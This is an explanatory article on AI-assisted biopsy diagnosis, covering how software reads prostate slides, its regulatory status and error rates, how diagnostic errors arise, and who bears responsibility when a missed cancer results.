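# Responsibility, error and per-case monitoring in AI-assisted diagnosis

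## How a biopsy is diagnosed when software also reads the slide

AI-assisted diagnosis is the use of trained software to help a clinician recognise disease in a scan, tissue sample or other test. In pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue and cells, the software analyses a digital image of a microscope slide and reports what it finds, such as a region suspicious for cancer. A pathologist still writes and authorises the diagnosis. Before that, one doctor takes the tissue, laboratory staff turn it into a slide, and a company builds the software, which a hospital buys. Another doctor then acts on the report. When the diagnosis is wrong, several of these people and organisations may have contributed, and it is often unclear who should answer for the harm. Engineers and regulators have looked for ways to catch the software's mistakes before they reach a patient, by checking each result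 automatically or by showing the pathologist what it was based on.

Prostate cancer is a convenient example because several commercial products analyse prostate biopsies, and at least one hospital laboratory has described in detail how it uses one daily.

### From the needle to the scanned slide

A man usually has a prostate biopsy because a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) or a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan suggested he might have cancer. Guided by ultrasound, the urologist pushes a hollow needle into the prostate and removes thin cylinders of tissue called cores, often about a dozen, with some taken from areas that looked abnormal on the MRI. The urologist knows the patient's history and where each core came from, but cannot see cancer in the tissue with the naked eye. The cores are a tiny fraction of the gland, and if the needle misses a tumour, neither a pathologist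 nor software can find it on the slides.

Laboratory staff preserve the cores in formalin, embed them in paraffin wax and cut slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. They stain the slices, normally with haematoxylin and eosin, which colour the cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the glass slide in thousands of small tiles and stitches them into one picture, called the whole-slide image. The file stores the tissue at several magnifications, so a viewer can zoom in without loading the whole picture (Wang and Odabachian, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*). A typical slide scanned at 20-fold magnification takes up 1 to 2 gigabytes.

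Staff check the image before the pathologist opens it, and software can now help. Aperio iQC DX, made by Leica Biosystems, marks blur, striping, missing tissue, air bubbles and pen marks, and a technician accepts or rejects the image. Staff can simply rescan a blurred slide, but if there is an air bubble they have to repair the glass slide first, according to the *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices. On one scanner, the product caught 94 percent of out-of-focus images. Technicians judge the quality of the image, not whether it shows cancer, and they cannot tell whether a small tumour lies deeper in the core than the slice they cut.

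### Training data and AI output

The diagnostic software is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable weights. Developers feed it images for which they already have an answer and adjust the weights until the program's answers match. A whole-slide image is too big to process at once, so developers cut it into patches. Matzko, Kucukgoz and colleagues (2026) report in *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* that Ibex Medical Analytics, an Israeli company, developed its prostate software with about 1.36 million patches from 549 slides that people had marked by hand. Other developers avoid the marking and use a single label for each slide. Their programs combine information from all of a slide's patches into one prediction.

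The reference answers mostly come from pathologists. When Ibex tested its product Galen Second Read for the US market, two independent experts judged each slide and a third settled disagreements, according to the FDA (2025). High accuracy in such a test means close agreement with experts who looked at the same slide. If the software had flagged a real cancer that the experts overlooked, the test would have counted the flag as a mistake. ArteraAI Prostate, which estimates how a known cancer will develop, has more reliable reference answers because, according to the FDA, it was trained on patient outcomes from clinical trials and studies, including 1,133 cases of distant metastasis and 931 deaths from prostate cancer.

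The AI output, meaning what the software reports on one case, is usually brief. Galen Second Read rates each slide as having a high or low likelihood of cancer. For a slide rated high, the pathologist also gets a score and a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the suspicious area. For a slide rated low, the pathologist gets only the rating, and so cannot tell whether the slide fell just short of the threshold or far below it. Paige Prostate, an older American product, marks a single point on a suspicious slide.

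These products work from the image alone. The web form for ArteraAI Prostate accepts clinical data, but the FDA notes that the data only appear in the printed report and do not enter the calculation. None of the products uses the PSA level or the MRI scan that led to the biopsy.

### The pathologist and the doctors who act on the report

The pathologist examines the slides, decides whether there is cancer and, if so, grades it with the Gleason score, which is based on how far the glands have lost their normal structure. The pathologist has the image, whatever the urologist wrote on the request form, and the AI output. The heatmap shows where the software found something, but not which features of the tissue raised its score. In doubtful cases the pathologist can order immunohistochemistry (extra stains that bind to particular proteins), ask for deeper slices or consult a colleague. This stage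 ends with sign-out, the formal authorisation of the diagnostic report.

*Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* (Deman, Broeckx and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of Ibex's prostate software at a hospital network in Antwerp. The pathologist opens the case in the company's cloud system and finds heatmaps and a report that the software has already partly filled in. The pathologist corrects and validates the report, and the system sends this amended AI output to the laboratory's own database and then to the patient's electronic record. A urologist reading the report cannot tell which entries began as AI suggestions unless the laboratory marks them.

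Pathologists in Antwerp ordered 2.13 extra stains per case once they had the software, down from 2.89 in the same months of the previous year. Deman and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more confident diagnosis, but they did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear whether the confidence was justified. Before launch, they tested the software on only 20 past cases. It agreed with the earlier diagnoses in all of them, but a tool that disagreed in 14 percent of cases would still pass a test of that size about one time in twenty. They argue that the remaining risk is limited because the pathologist can always look at the unaltered slide, but that depends on how well pathologists resist a wrong suggestion.

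In many hospitals, urologists, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists next discuss a patient with cancer at a multidisciplinary meeting. They compare the biopsy report with the MRI scan and the patient's history, and a mismatch can lead to a second look at the slides or another biopsy. Most of them rely on the signed report and may not know that software contributed to it. Benign results often never reach the meeting, so it is a weaker safeguard against a missed cancer than against a doubtful positive.

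The treating physician, often the same urologist, then discusses the options with the patient: regular monitoring without immediate treatment, surgery, or radiotherapy with or without drugs. ArteraAI Prostate is used at this stage. According to the FDA, the pathologist must already have diagnosed cancer, and chooses the slide with the highest Gleason score for upload. The software estimates the ten-year risk of metastasis and of death from the disease. The pathologist confirms that the uploaded slide contains cancer, approves the software's report and releases it to the physician who ordered it. The physician therefore receives separate diagnosis and risk reports, and the risk estimates depend on which slide the pathologist chose.

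### When the pathologist sees the AI output

Laboratories can fit the same software into this chain in different ways. In a second read, the pathologist reaches a diagnosis before seeing the AI output. In a concurrent read, the pathologist can see the output while examining the case, as in Antwerp. In triage, the software analyses cases before anyone has looked at them and moves urgent or suspicious ones up the queue. A pathologist still reads every case, but a cancer that the software ranks low may wait longer. In autonomous use, the software issues a result that no pathologist reviews.

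A second read preserves an independent human opinion, at least in principle, but it may catch only one kind of error. Galen Second Read examines only cases that the pathologist has called benign, so it can catch a missed cancer but not a benign case wrongly called cancer.

US regulators have authorised software for detecting cancer in tissue slides only as a second read, to supplement the pathologist's own review. *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026), a survey of authorisations up to April 2026 by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, lists two such products. The FDA authorised the first, Paige Prostate, in September 2021, based on a study in which 16 pathologists read 527 slide images. The agency acknowledged that the study had not evaluated the effect on patients' final diagnoses. Galen Second Read followed in January 2025 through the shorter 510(k) route,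 in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case Paige Prostate. The FDA cleared it for images from one Philips scanner, but not for making a diagnosis on its own or for ruling cancer out.

Other US authorisations cover software for different tasks. Innolitics lists Genius Cervical AI (January 2024), which helps laboratory staff interpret cervical smears; ArteraAI Prostate (July 2025); and four programs from 2004 to 2009 that score special stains. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database also includes ArteraAI Breast, cleared on 4 May 2026. The FDA's *TPLC* database describes its class as software that estimates prognosis from breast cancer slides. The FDA cleared Aperio iQC DX, the image checker, on 7 August 2026. The US rule for software that assists pathologists, eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users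 in digital pathology*, classifies such software as an in vitro diagnostic device, the category for laboratory tests on specimens from the body.

Europe has more products on the market. Matzko and colleagues discuss at least nine with the CE mark, which a product needs for sale there, and note that the UK also accepts the mark. They found European records much harder to search than American ones. All the authorised systems they identified, European and American, keep a person in the loop. They add that US laboratories may use software developed in-house without FDA authorisation, so a list of authorised products does not show everything in use.

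### How often a flag is right

Four quantities describe how well such software performs, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose it examines 1,000 biopsy cores, of which 100 contain cancer, and produces these results:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 54 | 149 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 846 | 851 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the software flags, here 95 of 100, or 95 percent. Specificity is the share of cancer-free cores that it does not flag, here 846 of 900, or 94 percent. Both figures are realistic, since Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, a summary of the FDA's decision, gives 94.5 and 94.0 percent for that software by itself. Prevalence is the share of cores with cancer, here 10 percent. A pathologist looking at a result would most like to know its predictive value. The positive predictive value, the chance that a flagged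 core has cancer, is 95 out of 149, or 64 percent. The negative predictive value, the chance that an unflagged core is free of cancer, is 846 out of 851, or 99.4 percent.

Predictive value changes with prevalence, even when the software stays the same. In the study behind Paige Prostate's authorisation, 171 of the 527 slides (about 32 percent) showed cancer. At that prevalence, 88 percent of the flags from the software in the table would be correct, instead of 64 percent. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) warn that predictive values from test sets with extra cancer cases may not hold in routine work.

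Cancer is less prevalent among the cores checked in a second read, because the pathologist has already found most of the cancers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cores contain cancer, and the pathologist has found 90 of them and called the other 910 cores benign. For simplicity, treat each core as a separate case. The FDA reports that Galen Second Read had a sensitivity of 81.0 percent and a specificity of 91.6 percent per slide. At those rates, it would flag 8 of the 10 missed cancers and about 76 benign cores, so roughly one flag in ten would be correct.

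Real cases have several slides, and each one can be wrongly flagged. Galen Second Read's specificity per case was only 46.9 percent, meaning that more than half of the cancer-free cases had at least one flagged slide. If wrong flags fell independently, a cancer-free case with nine slides would have a 45 percent chance of getting none, which is close to the reported figure.

All these numbers describe the software alone, and a pathologist using it may do better or worse. In a separate study for the FDA, 12 pathologists looked again at the slides that Galen Second Read had flagged. They corrected their reading of 41 of the 113 positive slides that they had first called benign. The other 72 include any positive slides that the software did not flag and any that it flagged but the pathologists still called benign.

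A pathologist cannot tell from average performance whether the AI output now on the screen is wrong. Per-case monitoring is meant to help with this. While the pathologist is still working on a case, an automatic check estimates whether the AI output is reliable, for example from the software's own uncertainty or from how little the slide resembles the training images. Aggregate monitoring tracks performance over many cases, so it can reveal a decline only after the fact, when some of the affected reports may already have gone out. Galen Second Read has a rudimentary per-case safeguard, since it gives no score when a slide has too little tissue or too much blur, but a sharp, complete image can still receive a wrong score.

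## What counts as a diagnostic error and where it begins

*Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* (Evans and Snead, 2024) cites the World Health Organization's definition of a diagnostic error as a missed, wrong or inappropriately delayed diagnosis. The College of American Pathologists' guideline for pathologists, *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026), similarly defines it as an interpretation of a sample that does not lead to a prompt, accurate diagnosis. Both definitions concern the patient's diagnosis, so a wrong software score on a slide is not yet a diagnostic error.

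A discrepancy is a difference between two readings of the same material. One reader may be wrong, or the case may be one on which good pathologists disagree. A near miss is an error that does not hurt the patient because someone catches it in time or no doctor acts on it. If the software misses a cancer and the pathologist finds it before sign-out, that is a near miss. Harm is injury to the patient, whether from an untreated cancer or from unnecessary tests and treatment.

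### Harmless errors and late diagnoses

*Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* (Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the errors the program IGUANA made on bowel biopsies would have harmed nobody. IGUANA is meant to report normal biopsies without a pathologist's review. In a test on 5,054 slides, it wrongly called 220 abnormal slides normal. Specialists then reviewed the records of 129 patients for whom the software had analysed every biopsy, and judged how much harm the misses would have caused. They concluded that 114 patients (88.4 percent) would have suffered no harm, often because another biopsy from the same patient showed the disease or the endoscopist had already removed a low-risk polyp that needed no follow-up. Ten patients would have suffered minimal harm, three minor, one moderate and one major. The most serious miss was an adenocarcinoma,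 a cancer of gland-forming tissue.

These are judgements about hypothetical events, and the reviewing pathologists knew the original diagnoses. The result also depends on patients having several biopsies. When the specialists assumed that each missed slide was the patient's only one, they judged that 57.1 percent of the misses would have caused some harm.

Human errors follow a similar pattern. Evans and Snead cite a review of prostate biopsies from 3,251 patients in which pathologists made 87 errors. Correcting them would definitely have changed the care of 15 patients and possibly that of another 17.

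A correct diagnosis can also come too late. The College of American Pathologists considers a second review timely if the pathologist finishes it and makes any necessary correction before treatment or other management begins. Evans and colleagues used a harm scale from the UK's Royal College of Pathologists, which counts a delay of less than three months as minimal harm and a longer one as minor harm. Even if the final report is correct, the harm is major if the delay causes serious illness or death.

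### Prostate grades

An error is harder to define when experts disagree about the right answer. In prostate cancer, the Gleason score is the sum of two patterns, each numbered from 3 (glands still well formed) to 5 (glands mostly gone). A score of 3+3 is grade group 1, 3+4 is group 2 and 4+3 is group 3. Groups 4 and 5 cover the higher scores. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a test set for prostate software, focuses on the distinction between patterns 3 and 4 because it influences whether a man is treated or only monitored regularly.

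Researchers usually measure agreement on grades with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (Ji, Zelic and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI model with three experienced pathologists on two sets of cores. On 347 cores chosen at random, the pathologists' average weighted kappas with each other ranged from 0.90 to 0.94, and the model's was 0.90. On 548 cancerous cores that two of the pathologists had already graded differently, the pathologists' ranged from 0.57 to 0.67, and the model's was 0.62. The same pathologists and model can therefore look excellent or mediocre, depending on how many difficult cores the test contains.

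No laboratory test can settle which grade a particular core should have, and patients' survival can only show whether the grades are useful on average. Ji and colleagues found that men whom the model placed in grade group 3 were nearly twice as likely to die of prostate cancer as men in group 1. Men in group 2 had an estimated 27 percent higher risk than men in group 1, but the data were compatible with no increase. Wrongly moving a core from group 1 to group 2 may therefore matter more because it leads to needless treatment than because it misstates the man's risk of dying.

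Researchers therefore use expert opinion as the reference standard. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), three AI models agreed with pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with each other. That test used only 59 slides, so it could have missed a modest difference.

Software can also agree with pathologists as well as they agree with each other and still make different kinds of errors. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026) tested prostate software against the consensus of two specialists. Its weighted kappa was a respectable 0.87, but it gave the same grade group on only 57 of 109 cancerous slides, grading 47 too high and 5 too low. Disagreements between two careful pathologists might partly cancel out over many patients, but a tool that usually grades too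 high would push many men towards more treatment.

It seems reasonable to call a difference of one grade group on a borderline core a discrepancy. "Error" fits better when few experts would defend the grade, or when a reader or program consistently grades too high or too low. Where agreement is poor, the College of American Pathologists recommends established grading systems, often with fewer categories, that focus on the distinctions that matter for treatment.

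### Error rates in ordinary pathology

Software should be compared with the care that patients already get, but published error rates for pathologists vary enormously:

| What was counted | Rate per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Disagreements between the original report and a second pathologist (median of published studies) | 183 |
| Major disagreements in the same studies | 59 |
| Corrected reports at 73 institutions | 4.7 |
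| Corrected reports in which the pathologist had misinterpreted the case | 0.7 |
| Discrepancies confirmed at two English departments' meetings | 0.7 |

The first two figures come from a review, cited by Evans and Snead, of 116 studies that used 81 different definitions of a major discrepancy. The next two come from *Surgical pathology report defects* (Volmar, Idowu and colleagues, 2014), a 2011 survey that counted 1,688 defects in 360,218 cases. Only 14.6 percent of the defects were misinterpretations. Most of the others were missing information, typing mistakes or similar problems that did not affect the diagnosis. The last figure comes from *An Analysis of Diagnostic Discrepancies* (Salem, Abdulvahab and colleagues, 2025), which found 26 discrepant cases among 38,824 specimens and no harm to patients.

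The rates depend heavily on how hard people look for errors. In a second review, another pathologist checks the diagnosis, whereas a laboratory corrects a report only if someone happens to notice a problem. *Bringing down defects in surgical pathology reports* (Paxton, 2012) includes a warning from Idowu, who worked on the survey, that a laboratory with very few recorded errors may not be looking hard enough. In that survey, 3.3 percent of the discoveries were made by chance and 3.6 percent through case reviews for tumour conferences. By contrast, multidisciplinary meetings uncovered 12 of the 26 English cases. The English departments counted cases serious enough to discuss at a special meeting, while the survey included every corrected typing mistake.

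IGUANA's miss rate, 4.4 percent of slides, can't fairly be compared with the much lower rate of corrected reports. The study checked the software against a diagnosis for every slide, and nobody checks pathologists' daily work that way.

### Sampling and slide choice

Some errors begin before the tissue reaches the laboratory. *Evaluation of errors related to surgical pathology specimens of different hospital departments* reports faults in 11.5 percent of 5,617 specimens at an Iranian hospital. The most common was a label that did not match the specimen. Most such faults are probably caught. But if two patients' samples are swapped, software can analyse both slides correctly and still contribute to two wrong diagnoses.

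Even when a slide comes from the right patient, the prediction can depend on which slide is chosen, as with ArteraAI Prostate. *Slide Selection Introduces Sampling-Induced Prediction Uncertainty in Digital Pathology AI* (Koyun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in breast cancer. The researchers trained six models on one public collection and tested them on another, which had 400 slides from 122 patients. The models predicted from the image alone whether a tumour had a high score on a 21-gene measure of recurrence risk, and whether it was positive for HER2, a protein that some cancer drugs target. The researchers changed only the slides, keeping the patients and the trained models the same.

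The table shows the range of the area under the curve (AUC) across the six models. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive patient higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Slides used for each patient | AUC, recurrence score | AUC, HER2 |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen at random | 0.773–0.862 | 0.653–0.768 |
| All available slides | 0.814–0.888 | 0.708–0.804 |
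| The most favourable slide | 0.948–0.972 | 0.867–0.919 |
| The least favourable slide | 0.460–0.636 | 0.399–0.560 |

The last two rows are more extreme than anything a laboratory would see, because Koyun and colleagues used the correct answers to pick the slides. If a model's scores vary at all from slide to slide, picking the worst slide for every patient will make it look bad. Comparing all slides with a random one is more realistic, and using all slides gives a gain of 0.026 to 0.041 for the recurrence score and 0.036 to 0.073 for HER2.

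Slides with little tumour explain part of the problem. When the researchers removed them and retested one model, the gap between its best and worst results for HER2 shrank from 0.366 to 0.267. The study does not show how much slide choice matters for detecting cancer or for a commercial product. The recurrence scores came from RNA data instead of the clinical test, and some of the tissue was frozen, whereas biopsies are usually formalin-fixed.

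### How the slide, the scan and the software go wrong

Pathologists learn to ignore a fold in the tissue or a bubble under the glass, but software may classify either as disease. The tool that Saraf and colleagues tested found all 109 cancerous slides, but it also called 3 of 41 benign slides cancerous. It placed two of the three in grade group 5, the most aggressive, because of a fold in one and a staining fault in the other. It also sometimes classified dense inflammation as high-grade cancer. The researchers had excluded slides with large out-of-focus areas, so the tool's perfect detection rate is little evidence of how it would perform on blurred scans.

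Other prostate software has made similar errors. In *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection*, most of the false positives were inflammation or benign tissue that resembles cancer. The missed cancers had no obvious common appearance, though some of the slides were poorly cut or stained.

A slide can also contain a stray fragment of tissue from another patient or another part of the body, which pathologists call a floater. *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models* describes earlier tests in which such fragments led software to report cancer. In one, the only false positive among 34 slides came from stomach tissue that the needle had picked up on its way to the pancreas. IGUANA's recorded misses, by contrast, included four slides with abnormal cells in a single fragment that may have been contamination.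 If it was, the software gave the right result for the patient even though it missed abnormal cells on the slide.

A new scanner, stain or hospital can also reduce accuracy, though not always by much. Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, trained a model to find breast cancer in Dutch lymph node slides. Its AUC fell only from 0.975 to 0.968 on Swedish slides, but among those it was 0.982 for the common ductal type and about 0.9 for the rarer lobular type. An average over all patients would largely hide this weakness. The adenocarcinoma that IGUANA missed was also of an unusual type, made up mainly of signet-ring cells, in which a large drop of mucus pushes the nucleus aside.

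Software may also receive tissue it was not built for. Evans and colleagues left slides from the small intestine out of their count of IGUANA's misses because the program is designed for the colon and rectum. In a busy laboratory, such a slide could easily be analysed unless staff or an automatic check recognised it as unfamiliar. Software may also lack a separate output for some findings. The tool that Saraf and colleagues tested has none for intraductal carcinoma, a growth of cancer inside the prostate's ducts, so the pathologist has to recognise it.

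*Perineural invasion in solid tumors*, a review of cancer spread along nerves, points out that software can make the same mistake on every similar case, sometimes with high confidence. A tired pathologist, by contrast, may miss a cancer one day and recognise a similar one another day. The software's consistency makes the fault easier to study once someone has noticed the pattern, but the fault can affect many patients before then.

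### From the pathologist's reading to treatment

Most of pathologists' interpretive errors do not involve software. Salem and colleagues identified 28 errors in their 26 cases. Of these, 20 arose while a pathologist was examining the slide, 6 before that and 2 in the writing of the report. Many of the misread cases were very difficult.

A pathologist who uses AI software can also adopt the software's mistakes. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes 920 AI-assisted readings of head and neck tissue. The pathologists missed the diagnosis in 35 readings, and in 19 of these the software was wrong too. The errors that the researchers attributed to the software came from only six cases with problems such as artefacts or tissue cut at an awkward angle. In four of the six, pathologists had found the cancer when they read without assistance. This points to automation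 bias, the tendency to follow wrong automated advice, although a pathologist may also give two different answers because the case is hard.

A correct reading can still turn into a wrong report if someone enters the wrong side of the body or leaves an incorrect AI suggestion in a partly filled-in form. The treating physician then has to receive the report, understand it and act on it. The College of American Pathologists notes that a late correction may go to the surgeon who ordered the biopsy after the patient has moved on to an oncologist. But physicians also discovered 44.6 percent of misidentifications in the survey by Volmar and colleagues, more than any other group, perhaps because they know the patient and can tell when a result does not fit.

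### A small cancer on a blurred scan

In an invented case, a 66-year-old man has a raised PSA level and a suspicious area on his MRI scan. The urologist takes twelve cores, one of which has a grade group 2 cancer less than a millimetre across at one end. The slide scanner fails to focus on that end. The software rates the slide as unlikely to contain cancer, and the pathologist, who can see the rating while reading the slide, signs out all twelve cores as benign.

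The technician had the first chance to prevent this. A rescan would have taken minutes, but most of the image was sharp, so it was easy to accept. The company could have tested its software on partly blurred slides and made it withhold a rating when part of the tissue was out of focus. The hospital could have included some poor scans in its trial before launch, which used only a few ordinary cases.

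The pathologist could have noticed the blur and asked for a new scan, or looked at the glass slide under a microscope. If neither was possible, the pathologist could have warned the urologist in the report that one core was hard to assess. Even on a sharp image, a cancer this small is easy to miss. In the study by Saraf and colleagues, the majority verdict of 11 pathologists working without AI was wrong on two cancerous slides, both with only small areas of low-grade cancer.

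The urologist knew that the MRI had looked suspicious, which a benign biopsy did not explain. The urologist could have asked for a second look at the slides, brought the case to the multidisciplinary meeting or repeated the biopsy. Comparing the biopsy result with the MRI is especially valuable because the MRI does not depend on the scanned slide image. The software and the pathologist both relied on that same blurred image, so both could easily fail. How much blame each person deserves depends partly on what their job required.

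If the technician rescans the slide and the pathologist finds the cancer before sign-out, this is a near miss. If a colleague finds it a week later, the patient has had a wrong diagnosis but probably no physical harm. If nobody finds it for two years and it spreads, the harm may be major. But the cancer might stay small, and the man might have chosen regular monitoring anyway, in which case missing it would have made little difference to his health.

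### Reported harm from diagnostic AI

Nobody has a reliable count of patients harmed by diagnostic AI. The main American source is the FDA's MAUDE database, which collects reports of malfunctions and injuries involving medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* notes that the FDA had authorised 950 AI devices by August 2024 but that it is unclear how well MAUDE captures the kinds of problems they cause.

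Relevant reports are hard to find. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* searched MAUDE by manufacturer and product name and sorted the results by problem code. The broad code for software problems covers ordinary programs as well as AI, so a frozen screen and a missed tumour can fall into the same category. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases*, a review of several regulators' records, found no AI-specific codes in the device naming systems and large differences in how much detail the reports gave. In the United States, manufacturers must report adverse events, but reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients.

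MAUDE also has weaknesses that affect every kind of device. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of heart catheters, lists substantial under-reporting and the lack of any record of how often doctors use a device. Ten reports could therefore come from a hundred uses or from a million.

Under-reporting is probably worse for diagnostic software than for catheters. A doctor may notice a catheter failure during the procedure, but a missed cancer can take years to discover, and by then the patient's record contains a benign report signed by a pathologist. To connect the harm to the software, someone would have to re-examine the old slide and check the AI output, which the laboratory may not have kept. Hospitals may not tell patients about errors either. Medscape's *Ethical Issues Arise With Error Disclosures, Artificial Intelligence in Pathology* (2025) quotes Suzanne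 Dintzis, who co-chaired the panel behind the College of American Pathologists' guideline, as saying that harmful errors "are often not disclosed". A study like the one on IGUANA gives a better idea of the risk, even though the harm in it is hypothetical, because it started with every miss the researchers could find instead of relying on reports.

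## Who is responsible for an AI-assisted diagnosis

In the case of the blurred scan, the technician, the company, the hospital, the pathologist and the urologist could each have prevented the missed cancer. Calling them all responsible explains little, because the word has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with a sea captain who is responsible for the safety of his passengers, gets drunk and is then responsible for the loss of his ship.

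Causal responsibility means that something a person did or failed to do contributed to the outcome. Role responsibility means the duties that come with a person's position, such as a pathologist's duty to examine every slide before sign-out. Moral responsibility means that a person deserves blame or praise, which usually requires that they could have acted differently and knew, or should have known, what was at stake. Liability is the legal obligation to compensate for harm, and it depends on each country's law.

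A person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. If a technician accepts a scan with a fault that nobody could have seen, and the fault leads to a missed cancer, the technician has helped cause the error but is not to blame. A pathologist who signs a report without opening the last slide has neglected a duty, even if that slide is benign and the patient is unharmed. According to *Contextual diagnostic framework for evaluating histopathology grey zones*, a proposal for assessing borderline cases, a diagnostic error is not necessarily negligence, and laboratories and institutions may share responsibility for it. The reporting pathologist must still notice when the tissue does not fit the clinical picture, investigate further or ask for help, and record any doubt.

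### Many hands, the responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Responsibility for a biopsy report can be hard to identify for the same reason. In the blurred-scan case, each lapse was minor and would probably have done no harm on its own.

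Thompson argued that individuals are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they acted neither in excusable ignorance nor under compulsion. He rejected the two easy answers of blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the organisation as a whole. On his view, a careless pathologist is no less careless because the technician was careless too. But to apply Thompson's test, an investigator needs to know who accepted the scan and what the software's output was, and a laboratory may not have kept that information.

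In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A neural network's behaviour comes from its training, and neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that learning machines will cause harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. One of his examples was a program that identified lung cancer cells in needle biopsies.

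The philosopher Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that such a gap is not inevitable, because people decide which machines to release and who is responsible for them. This reply works well for most pathology software. A developer cannot predict which core the software will misread, but can measure how often it errs and on what kinds of tissue. A company that sells software known to miss one cancer in twenty accepts that risk, as does a hospital that buys it. Matthias's gap remains only for errors that reasonable testing would not have revealed.

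The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more worried that the wrong person would be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In one of her cases, Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had little practice doing so. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes.

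People at the front line sometimes do deserve the blame. We can't call blame misplaced without knowing how much control the person had, and pathologists usually have more than those pilots. They can hold back a report, ask for another stain or show the slide to a colleague. But a pathologist with a long queue and a report the AI has already partly filled in may have little practical chance to do these things.

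### Does the signer answer for everything?

The simplest rule is that whoever signs the report answers for all of it. In *Swiss digital pathology recommendations*, the Swiss Digital Pathology Consortium makes the final diagnosis the pathologist's responsibility and requires a board-certified pathologist to review AI results. An argument for giving the signer the whole responsibility has three premises:

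1. The signer controls the diagnosis, because no report leaves the laboratory without a signature.
2. The signer can tell when the software is wrong.
3. Everyone else only supplies tools.

Pathologists control the wording of the report but have much less control over what leads up to it. They do not choose where the biopsy needle goes, and often do not choose the software, its settings or the day's workload. Their control also depends on when they see the AI output, and is greatest when they see it only after reading the slide themselves. King, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted*, interviewed 20 consultant pathologists and 5 trainees in the north of England. One feared that highlighted regions would draw attention away from the rest of the slide, and some wanted the software to act as a second reader.

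The signer's ability to tell when the software is wrong depends on the task. If the software claims that a region contains cancer, pathologists can check by looking at the region, although the software is most likely to mislead them on cases that they also find hard. In the head and neck study described earlier, many of the pathologists' misses coincided with a software error. Pathologists cannot tell from a slide that a ten-year risk of metastasis, like the one from ArteraAI Prostate, should have been 8 percent instead of 15.

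Knowing where a product tends to fail would also help, but that information is hard to get. The Royal College of Pathologists told the UK parliament in its *House of Lords Science & Technology Committee consultation* (2026) that pathologists struggle to find performance data independent of the supplier. It cited a review of 26 approved image-analysis products, only half of which had public evidence of clinical validation. Manufacturers had typically funded or written the validation studies, and only 15 percent of the studies included tests on UK patients.

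The developer and the hospital do more than supply a tool, because their decisions affect the diagnosis. Unlike a microscope, diagnostic software can classify a biopsy core as benign. The developer chooses a threshold that determines how many cancers the software will miss, and the hospital decides whether pathologists see the result before or after forming their own opinion. Even the maker of a simple tool is responsible for knowingly selling a faulty one.

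One pathologist interviewed by King and colleagues compared signing out an unchecked AI result to "getting a trainee to report a case and then not reviewing it". The comparison is a good argument for reviewing every case, but a weaker one for making the signer solely responsible, since a careless trainee is also to blame, and so is a hospital that leaves the supervisor no time to supervise. With AI, the people who built, tested and installed the software can share the blame, although the software itself cannot.

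Under this rule, the patient knows whom to ask, and at least one person has a strong reason to look carefully. It seems right that the signer should still have to examine the case and explain the diagnosis afterwards. But making the signer responsible for a concealed software fault or an impossible workload would create the crumple zone that Elish described, and would give the company and the hospital less reason to prevent further errors.

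### Should responsibility follow the power to prevent the error?

The rival view is that people should answer for the errors they could have prevented. Many respondents to a British consultation favoured something like it. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) summarises 761 responses to the UK's medical device regulator. One industry organisation wanted to divide responsibility by "who controls what across the AI lifecycle". A healthcare professional wanted liability to reflect control, reasonable reliance on the software and the adequacy of safeguards. The argument can again be put in three premises:

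1. People deserve blame only for errors that they had the power to prevent.
2. Investigators can find out who had that power.
3. People who know that they will have to answer for an error will work harder to prevent it.

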